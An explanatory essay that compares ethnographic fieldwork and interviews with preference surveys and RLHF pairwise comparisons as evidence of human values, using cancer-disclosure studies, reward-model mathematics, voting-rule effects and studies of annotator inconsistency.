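# What ethnographic methods reveal about human values that preference surveys miss

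## Values, preferences and the methods compared

Most companies that build AI systems learn what people want by asking them to compare or rate answers. Anthropologists learn what people value more slowly, by living among a group, taking part in its daily life, writing down what its members do and interviewing them at length. The two methods produce different evidence about human values, and the difference is large for some of the questions people bring to AI systems.

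Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to tell her elderly father that he has terminal cancer. In reply A, the assistant urges her to tell him directly and suggests how to begin. In reply B, it first asks who in the family should decide whether to tell him at all.

An annotator is a person whom a company pays or recruits to compare, rate or label AI outputs. Suppose an annotator reads two replies, A and B, and clicks on B as the better one. The company learns that she judged B better than A, but not why.

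A questionnaire reveals a little more. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) asked nearly the same question of 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The yes-or-no question was whether a doctor who believes that a patient's cancer is incurable should tell the patient about the cancer. Among European Americans, 87% answered yes, compared with 47% of Korean Americans. When asked who should decide about life support, 57% of the Korean Americans chose the family and 28% the patient, so many of them would presumably have clicked on B.

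The same project then sent anthropologists to hold two-hour interviews with 80 of the 800. Frank, Blackhall and colleagues (1998) focused *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* on one of them, a 79-year-old Korean immigrant they call Mrs. Kim. Her children had hidden her cancer from her until about two years after the operation, and she thought they had done a good thing. She also helped explain two survey results that seemed to conflict. Of the Korean Americans, 78% had agreed that doctors should never stop life-sustaining machines, yet only 14% wanted resuscitation for themselves in a hopeless coma. Mrs. Kim held both views. She would rather die sooner, but she believed that children who let a parent die without trying to prevent it fail in *tori*, the proper way of life, so the decision belonged to them. When the interviewer asked whether this was contradictory, she agreed that it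 was but said it was still the right thing to do.

A year of fieldwork would also show what relatives do when nobody is asking them about it. The anthropologist Dwaipayan Banerjee spent a year doing such fieldwork in India, partly alongside a Delhi organisation that takes palliative care to poorer cancer patients at home, and describes it in an essay on NYU's medical humanities site. Banerjee (2019) traces the secrecy around cancer there to local ideas of care and rejects the view that it marks a cultural deficiency. In the father's case, field notes might record who goes into the consulting room, what the family calls the medicine, and whether he has guessed. In the interview study *Communication issues between caregivers and patients with concealment of advanced-stage cancer*, one daughter told her father that his morphine was a painkiller, and another put her father's rectal cancer down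 to haemorrhoids. The Korean Americans whom Frank and colleagues interviewed said that dying patients often work out the truth by *nunchi* (inference) while their families keep shielding them from it. If the father already knows, telling him is a different act from the one assumed in both replies.

Drawing on ethnographic research with Indian cancer patients, Van Hollen (2017) argues in *Handle with Care* that both sides of the ethical dispute over disclosure overemphasize the content of the information. A survey that only asks people to choose between two options could not capture that objection.

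### Preference and value

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which a person shows by a choice or a rating. A value is what a person or group holds to be good, right or important, and uses to judge choices, including their own. People can look back at a choice they made and think it was wrong, which they could not do if their values were the same thing as their choices.

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* and give an example. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher's digital assistant knows that the teacher has refused such requests before, and politely refuses this one in the teacher's name. The teacher would have granted the extension, but the assistant knew only about the earlier refusals, not the values behind them.

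Precedents mislead in this way because people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone may click on B out of respect for the eldest member of a family, because she fears the news will crush the father, or because B lets the father say how much he wants to know. She may also just like an assistant that asks before it advises. Real families' reasons for concealing illness vary as much. In *The sky on our shoulders*, a study of families facing advanced lung cancer, some caregivers hid the diagnosis to spare the patient despair and protect the family from stigma, and one was thinking of the children, who still had to go to school. *Talking morphine*, on Indian cancer care, cites fieldwork in which hiding symptoms protected poor households from the cost of treatment. Free treatment would remove this last motive but not the others, so someone who knew only that these families concealed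 illness could not predict which of them would stop.

### The methods

A preference survey is any instrument that records how people choose among or rate options that its designers fixed in advance. Examples include opinion polls and pairwise comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score well.

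Ethnography is the study of a group's way of life through long first-hand contact, and the written account of that study. Its central technique is participant observation, in which the researcher takes part in people's daily life while recording what they do and say. For *Mothers’ reproductive and medical history misinformation practices*, a study of maternity care in Ghana, the researcher found a credible role in two public hospitals and spent 22 months there, in stretches of one to six months, watching how staff and mothers dealt with each other and asking them what they meant by their actions. Ethnographers often aim at thick description, a term Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of an act includes what it means to the people involved, while a thin description gives only the outward behaviour. An elicitation interview is narrower and quicker than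 fieldwork. The researcher asks open questions to draw out the reasons, distinctions and experiences behind a judgement.

### Eight kinds of information

A full record of what people value would hold eight kinds of information. Several of the examples below come from *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, for which Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients at five hospitals in Jiangsu Province, China, for one to three hours each.

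1. Ranking: which option a person puts first. The click on B gives this.
2. Strength: by how much. An annotator who finds B slightly more tactful and one who finds A cruel produce the same click, unless the form also asks them how much better B is.
3. Reasons. One relative kept a diagnosis from a mother who already suffered from mild depression. A wife told her husband the truth because he made the family's decisions and the illness would affect his work as a teacher.
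4. The meaning of the act, to the people involved and those around them. Mrs. Kim explained that in Korea a family that lets a parent die in hospital looks unfilial to others. An American family might see the same death as good care.
5. Actual conduct. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, of whom 70.5% favoured telling patients directly and 72.1% in practice left the decision to the family.
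6. The circumstances in which the value applies. Some families held the news back until surgery had gone well, then told the patient at home. Others reopened the question when the cancer returned.
7. Conflict between values, including a refusal to trade one for another. Lou and Liu (2022), in *To Tell or Not to Tell*, surveyed 571 older adults in Shanghai about disclosure and classed half of them as holding conflicting values. Only 34% consistently favoured openness, for themselves and for those close to them.
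8. Who holds the value. In one of the Jiangsu families the eldest uncle had the final say, the brother who was paying for most of the treatment agreed with him, and everyone else followed. Pooled studies that Hu and colleagues cite put the share of Chinese cancer patients who want to know their diagnosis at nearly 90%, while about half of relatives chose to conceal it (the estimates for relatives run from a third to two thirds). "What the family wants" may be what the uncle wants.

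### The argument against preferences, and the reply

AI research has mostly worked with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the fullest philosophical case against this focus on preferences, which they call preferentism, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. A preferentist thinks that people act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences, that a utility function (one number for each outcome) can represent those preferences, and that an AI system is aligned when it maximises that number for its user, or some total of it for many users.

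To get from choices to numbers, researchers usually assume what they call Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person chooses an option grows with the exponential of its expected utility. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is high they almost always pick the best option. Researchers use the formula to infer the utilities that best explain a large set of observed choices. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis of reward models.

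Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that a preference contains very little information. It orders two options, and it might stand for a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered verdict. In each case, it doesn't explain why one option is better, and without the reason nobody can tell how the person would want it extended to a new case. A third family learns nothing from knowing only that one Jiangsu family concealed and another told. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking mixes values with everything else that influences people's choices, such as habit, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships would give the same ranking whether the motive was ambition or other people's expectations.

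Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct preferences from their values in three stages. A person first evaluates the options using several concepts, such as honesty or kindness, that both describe and judge an act. The person then weighs these evaluations against each other, where possible, and finally decides. A click records only the decision, not the evaluations or weighing that led to it.

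The weighing can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Making one option slightly better would break a tie but not close a gap. A utility function cannot represent a gap because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The problem does not seem to be only theoretical. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study with two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. An annotator torn between honesty to the father and loyalty to his family must still select an option.

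Finally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask annotators which answer is more helpful, less harmful, or closer to the instructions, rather than what they would want for themselves. They call the results "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. The annotator who chose B may have applied a standard of helpfulness competently and would still, with her own father, have gone straight to the hospital and told him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that RLHF, whatever its users call it, trains systems to meet norms for a role, and that the people affected by those norms should negotiate them openly. This seems right, and it means that annotators' choices are still useful as evidence about a standard, though not as a direct measure of anybody's values.

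Surveys have the advantage that choices can be observed and compared. Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 people the same questions, so they could show that ethnicity predicted the answers better than education or income did. The survey also gave Frank and colleagues a contradiction to explain, and no amount of time with Mrs. Kim would have shown how many others shared it. Interviews can also leave a person's values unclear. Mrs. Kim first said she would sign nothing in advance about her treatment. After the interviewer explained the purpose of such a document and asked again, she said "Sure", but then doubted that her children would act on it.

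Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise preference scores but accept that a score is compact, whereas a list of every comparison a person might make would be endless and no help in a new situation. They think a single score works well enough in narrow settings like buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know how to weigh one thing against another. Edelman and colleagues want richer, "thick" models of value, but admit that these are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

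So the argument is stronger against defining values as preferences than against using preferences as evidence of values. A preference is not a value, but enough well-chosen comparisons might still reveal a good deal about a person's values. Choosing those comparisons is difficult. Edelman and colleagues point out that the possible comparisons are infinite, and that to find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular conflicts, such as truth against kindness or a promise that has become hard to keep. Only someone who already understands integrity would know to ask about those. Similarly, before any annotator could prefer Reply B, somebody had to know that in some families the patient does not decide.

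## Pairwise comparisons and the reward models trained on them

When an annotator chooses between two replies, the company records the question, the chosen reply and the rejected one. Developers then fit a reward model to many thousands of these records, and this step determines how much of the annotators' judgement reaches the finished AI system.

### From a click to a trained model

RLHF starts with a language model that developers have already trained to follow instructions, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators compare two or more answers to the same prompt. The answers usually come from the model in training or a closely related one, because comparisons of other models' answers help less. Developers often split rankings of several answers into pairs. On some forms, annotators also rate how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early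 interface had an eight-point scale for this, but its researchers reduced each rating to a binary choice when they trained the reward model.

The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces the score, r. The Bradley–Terry model turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. A lead of 1 raises its chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews its uses in sport, psychometrics, social choice and machine learning.

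To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, averaged over all the recorded clicks:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

Suppose an annotator chose answer B over answer A. The loss for that comparison is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two equally, 0.13 if it scores B higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores A higher by 2. Training reduces this loss, so it raises the scores of answers like those people chose and lowers the scores of answers like those they rejected.

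In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for what people want and too much optimisation against it makes the answers worse. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this step, which amounts to:

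new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(k · r)

The weaker the penalty, the larger k is.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same clicks without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r shows that an answer's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to give that answer than the starting model was. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the loss, so developers can train the language model directly on the clicks. Lambert describes it as a simpler way to solve the same problem. Because DPO learns from the same clicks, it has no more information about the annotators than a reward model does.

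### What a 60% majority can mean

Suppose 100 annotators compare the replies about the father's diagnosis, and 60% of the clicks go to A. The fit is best when the predicted share equals the observed one, which gives

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

Two very different groups of 100 annotators could produce the same 60–40 split in favor of A. Every annotator might be torn and pick A six times out of ten, or 60 might always pick A and 40 always pick B. The gap between the reward scores for A and B is 0.405 either way, so we can't tell from the scores whether individual annotators were unsure or disagreed with each other.

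The raw data cannot distinguish the torn annotators from the divided ones either, because it contains only one anonymous click per person. If each annotator judged two pairs like this one, the torn annotators would switch sides 48% of the time and the divided ones never would. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how the different types of people are distributed, while one is not. How long a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

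The size of the gap measures how reliably clicks favour one answer, not how strongly annotators feel. If all 100 annotators found A very slightly better and clicked on it every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and only limits on the training would keep the learned gap finite. If 60 mildly preferred A and the other 40 thought it cruel, the gap would still be 0.405.

Optimisation can then make the model give the majority's preferred reply almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reply. The trained model gives A 60% of the time when k is 1 and 88% when k is 5. When k is 10 it gives A 98% of the time, so the 40 people who wanted B would hardly ever see it.

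### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It includes who the annotator is, which standard she applies, and random error.

The survey by Blackhall and colleagues suggests how much this could matter in the father's case. Suppose that European Americans chose A 87% of the time and Korean Americans 47%, the same rates at which they wanted the doctor to tell the patient. A reward model fitted only to the European Americans would score A 1.90 higher than B, and one fitted only to the Korean Americans would score B 0.12 higher than A. A model fitted to equal numbers of both would score A 0.71 higher. A reward model can learn to score answers differently when the prompt mentions a Korean family, but if the daughter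 does not mention her background, it can only give the pooled score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which pooling does more obvious harm. A company builds a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, so they lose 1 on some scale of benefit, while the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2, but only 20% of users choose the information, so including it scores 1.39 lower than omitting it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

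They prove that more data does not solve this problem, because in general even unlimited comparisons do not reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. However, if annotators differ only through random error, and the error follows the same distribution for every answer, the fitted scores do rank the answers by average benefit. Giving strong feelings more weight is not always good either, since, as they point out, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

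They also tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which about half the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so for 52.4% of the prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions. One trained on both, without labels showing which was which, preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the jailbreaks.

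Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the combined data did contain signs of a conflict. In another version, they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, and the jailbreak rate fell to 13.4% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method can flag answers on which annotators seem to conflict, but someone still has to find out what the conflict is about. The researchers recommend examining those answers qualitatively.

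### Three replies and a voting rule

With more than two answers, the fit also has to settle disputes between groups. Add Reply C, which advises the daughter on how to keep the diagnosis from her father, and suppose the annotators fall into three equal groups:

- People who believe in openness rank the replies A, B, C.
- People who would leave the matter to the family rank them B, C, A.
- People who want to spare the father rank them C, A, B. If he has to find out, they would rather he heard it from his daughter than in a family quarrel.

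Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer reply A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Each reply wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three get the same score. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance of either reply being preferred in every pair, as it would if the annotators had no preferences.

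A different mix of annotators produces a winner, though perhaps not the expected one. Suppose 60% rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and every pair comes up equally often. Setting A's score at zero gives:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
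| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model gives B the highest score, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other replies. It predicts that A will win 42% of its comparisons with B, but A actually wins 60%. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, moved B to the top. Without C, A would have led B by 0.405.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate if comparisons are unlimited and each answer can take any score. This is the ranking produced by the Borda count, a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, which starts from the fact that each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate at the best fit. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by observed win rate.

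One argument for the rule is that many people would think B the fairer result, since no annotator ranked it last and 40% ranked A last. The usual complaint is that a Borda count favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

But many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. In the table, A wins both of its contests, so it would come first. A step that looks like data cleaning therefore determines whether the assistant tells the daughter to speak to her father or to ask who should decide.

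Which replies are sampled can matter as much. If the replies shown to the three equal groups also include a paraphrase of C, B usually beats both versions and A usually loses to both. B's average therefore rises to 56% and A's falls to 44%, although no annotator has changed her mind. Language models often produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

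A Borda count also rewards tactical voting. In the table, the 60% who want A could mark C as better than B, against their real opinion. B's average would then drop to 40%, and A would come first. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users who cared about an issue might.

Real reward models do not meet the conditions of the proof because they have to score answers that nobody has compared, which creates further problems. For simple linear reward models, researchers have constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer but the fitted model scores the other higher. Some other methods don't use a single score. One of these, Nash learning from human feedback, trains towards a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. For the three equal groups, it would give each reply a third of the time. This preserves the disagreement, but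 a daughter who asked once would still get only one of the three replies.

### What the score leaves out

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the father's question leaves the loss unchanged, so the fitted scores don't show whether the replies are all good or all bad. An annotator who finds both replies heartless still has to choose one. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

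Some forms let annotators declare a tie, and Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model adds a parameter for ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes this extension among its ranking methods. But a tie cannot represent a preferential gap or a refusal to trade one value for another.

Clicks also provide no evidence about answers that nobody saw. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) audited seven preference datasets with this in mind. For each pair of answers, they computed a numerical summary of how the texts differed, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such summaries into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". After these steps, they checked which features were associated with winning, controlling for length.

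Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed in substance, such as whether they discussed social justice. If every answer to a question takes a secular view, annotators' choices can't reveal a preference for a traditional one.

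The audit also shows that a choice can be misleading without the reason for it. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower than others. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the person had asked. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to score such answers lower where sustainability is relevant.

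Some annotators in that dataset explained in writing why they chose an answer. Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether 5,000 of these explanations matched the features found in the pair. It judged that 60.4% matched at least one, compared with 33.3% when the features were picked at random from those absent from the pair. So researchers can recover some of people's reasons from the answers and the choices between them, at least when those reasons concern something visible in the answer. They could not recover a thought about the annotator's own father this way.

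Preference datasets can contradict each other. On Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, answers that refused a request had a predicted win rate 31 points lower. In HH-RLHF, the predicted win rate was 14 points lower for answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Developers often combine such datasets and train one reward model on the conflicting preferences. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Arena votes that had gone against refusals and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected by chance, to 46.2%. Performance elsewhere did not fall, but the method depended on deciding in advance which votes were wrong.

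People who rated the same dataset also differed in their preferences. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. A company could safely give those people paragraphs. Movva and colleagues are more cautious about personalising political views, which might put users in echo chambers.

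### When reward models and raters disagree

A reward model's scores do not always match the annotators' choices, even on the comparisons used to train it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model with 435 million parameters before and after training on the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF. The model gave the higher score to the answer people had chosen in 57% of the pairs before training and 74% after. The remaining 26% included 18% in which the scores contradicted the human choice both before and after training, and 8% in which they matched it before training but not after.

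A reward model can contradict annotators without being at fault. When annotators split 60 to 40, even a perfectly fitted model contradicts 40% of their choices. To look for causes, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer as helpful or not and harmless or not. In 73% of the pairs, both answers got the same labels, and the researchers often could not tell them apart either. Where the labels differed, they matched the annotators' choices on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the annotators throughout, but on only 34% of those where it had contradicted them throughout. The two models, though trained separately, therefore tended to disagree with the annotators on the same pairs.

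Revel and colleagues suspect that much of the trouble comes from confused or noisy data. That is plausible, but two models could also agree because both miss the same problems. The study's results come from one small reward model and one dataset, so the 26% figure may not hold for larger systems.

When annotators disagree, developers must decide how much of the disagreement to keep. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, tested several ways of doing so. The study collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. When several people rated the same answer, they differed in about 85% of cases. People also rated as toxic 20.8% of the answers that they themselves rated as emotionally aware, a combination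 that a single score would hide.

The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models with DPO and measured how far toxicity fell. Ratings on a five-point scale lowered it by 0.242 on their measure, a three-point scale by 0.225, and a binary scale by 0.198. The way they handled disagreement mattered more:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
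| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Some of these treatments throw away data, which could explain part of the difference but not all of it. Averaging and using a single rater both leave one rating per answer, but averaging did much better, so the raters' disagreement evidently contained useful information.

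But on the binary scale, people agreed or disagreed that a single answer was toxic, so the experiment did not test pairwise comparison, in which people choose between two answers. Ali and colleagues also measured success by how little toxicity another model, GPT-4o mini, found in the output. GPT-4o mini matched human experts 85% of the time, but a less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters better. The experiment is good evidence against discarding ratings, but it provides little evidence about how well any scale captures values.

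### What comparisons do well

Most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one or to state the rules for writing one. In a pairwise comparison, annotators only have to recognise the better answer, which takes little time. The results are easy to combine because thousands of people answer questions of the same form. No interviewer has to interpret what they meant.

The method works best when people largely agree and their remaining differences are mistakes. If one reply to the daughter were clear and the other garbled, it would hardly matter who chose between them or why. Movva and colleagues found that direct, on-topic answers did well across their datasets, and in Community Alignment this feature raised the predicted win rate by 36 points. In such cases, the exception that Siththaranjan and colleagues proved is a fair approximation, and a higher score probably means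 a better answer.

Forced choices can be informative about values, and some predict what people later do. But a disagreement about clarity looks the same in the dataset as a disagreement about whether a dying man should know his diagnosis. Annotators' ratings may also be unstable or reflect their instructions, which makes it even harder to tell what a given choice means.

### Human comparisons in 2026

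When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, human comparisons were the only practical source of preference data. They are now one source among several. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI rater costs less than a cent.

Developers often don't need raters for mathematics and code, because a program can check whether the answer is correct or the software passes its tests. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers better follows them. Rubrics are more specific than these principles. If a user asks for five artefacts for a museum exhibition, a rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and include softer criteria such as engaging language. A language model then grades each answer against the rubric.

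Human comparisons are still useful alongside AI raters. Lambert describes human data as noisy but low in bias, and AI judgements as consistent but prone to systematic bias, such as a model favouring its own answers. Some research suggests sending the hardest cases to people and the rest to AI raters. Leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, though they do not publish how much of it they use in their latest models.

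An AI rater that compares Replies A and B still produces a choice between them, so a reward model trained on its choices has the same limits. Written principles do at least record a reason, but it is the reason of whoever wrote the principle, and Halpern and colleagues note that a list of principles itself comes from combining people's preferences. Somebody also has to settle conflicts between the principles, since honesty would favour telling the father and respect for families would favour asking the family first.

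## Studies of the people who give the ratings

A researcher can test whether a rating reflects a settled preference by asking the same person for it again. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions months apart often contradicted themselves. On several issues, their two sets of answers were so weakly correlated that many of them seemed to have no opinion. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

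Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in RLHF data. They argue that developers have worked hard to combine annotators' answers but have rarely checked whether those answers express preferences.

### Asking the same annotator again

Most preference datasets can't be used for this check because an annotator rarely sees the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which some annotators scored identical or similar items. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

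The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then found similar prompts by measuring how closely the lists matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if an annotator's scores for the two prompts differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of the differences within annotators.

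By this test, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello", a polite offer of help, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

Both percentages probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs matched in both prompt and answer. In the others, people mostly gave different scores to different answers, which is what raters are supposed to do. In a larger check of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent, but that figure presumably has the same problem, because PRISM participants score several models' answers to the same prompt.

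The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful. For example, they judged a request for the personal details a school keeps on its pupils to be more harmful than a question about how it records grades. An annotator who agreed, and scored the first request 20 points higher, would still count toward the 35.7%. The researchers also made a stricter count of only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between the others. That gave 78 observations, or 11.6%.

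Wording did affect the scores. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of observations differed by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, both prompts asked for help running a nuclear reactor dangerously. One annotator gave 100 to the version about overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and 0 to the version about maximising power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The group as a whole scored the first version 15 points higher, so perhaps the two prompts were not quite equivalent, since the first sounds like sabotage and the second more like recklessness.

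All these results concern scores, whereas reward models usually learn from choices between two answers. An annotator who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day would still put the same answer first. But scores and choices can also conflict. In a 1971 study of gambling by Lichtenstein and Slovic, people chose one bet over another yet put a higher price on the one they had turned down. We therefore can't tell from the instability that Ghafouri and colleagues found in scores how often an annotator would switch between Reply A and Reply B.

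### Why a rating changes

The researchers looked more closely at the 44 inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The two scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the pairs by hand into four types, and they think developers should treat each type differently.

| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
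| Non-attitude | The reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | An answer that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it in training |

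A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The annotator who scored the answer about Kanye West may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. Both views are reasonable, so the scores contain some information about what the annotator cares about. Mrs. Kim's change of answer about signing a document in advance may be another example, since her values presumably stayed the same during the interview.

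The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, but they had selected all 44 for being inconsistent, so the figure can't show what share of annotators' ratings are non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases involved a value-laden question, and none of those was classed as a non-attitude. Eighteen of the non-attitudes were pleasantries such as greetings and thanks, and the other seven were answers to factual questions.

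Their method made this pattern likely. They classified each case by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content, and for a greeting they answered no. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe what an annotator was thinking. A non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. These cases therefore add little to the argument that people often lack settled views on moral questions, which rests mainly on the older survey research.

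### When a rating can be trusted

Ghafouri and colleagues do not want developers to abandon RLHF. They think ratings measure preferences reasonably well when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging and already hold stable views, and when the rating form records those views accurately. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one probably meet these conditions. A preference is also more likely to be genuine if it stays the same when the question is reworded, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what the person actually chooses.

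One objection to their account is that the annotators were careless. The researchers reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. This shows that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part, because carelessness may also vary with the type of content. Someone who has rated hundreds of answers may stop thinking about greetings while still thinking carefully about reactors.

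Another objection is that better statistical models could account for the noise, for instance by estimating each annotator's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such a model would treat an empty answer and a context-dependent one as different amounts of the same noise. They also argue that the noise skews ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

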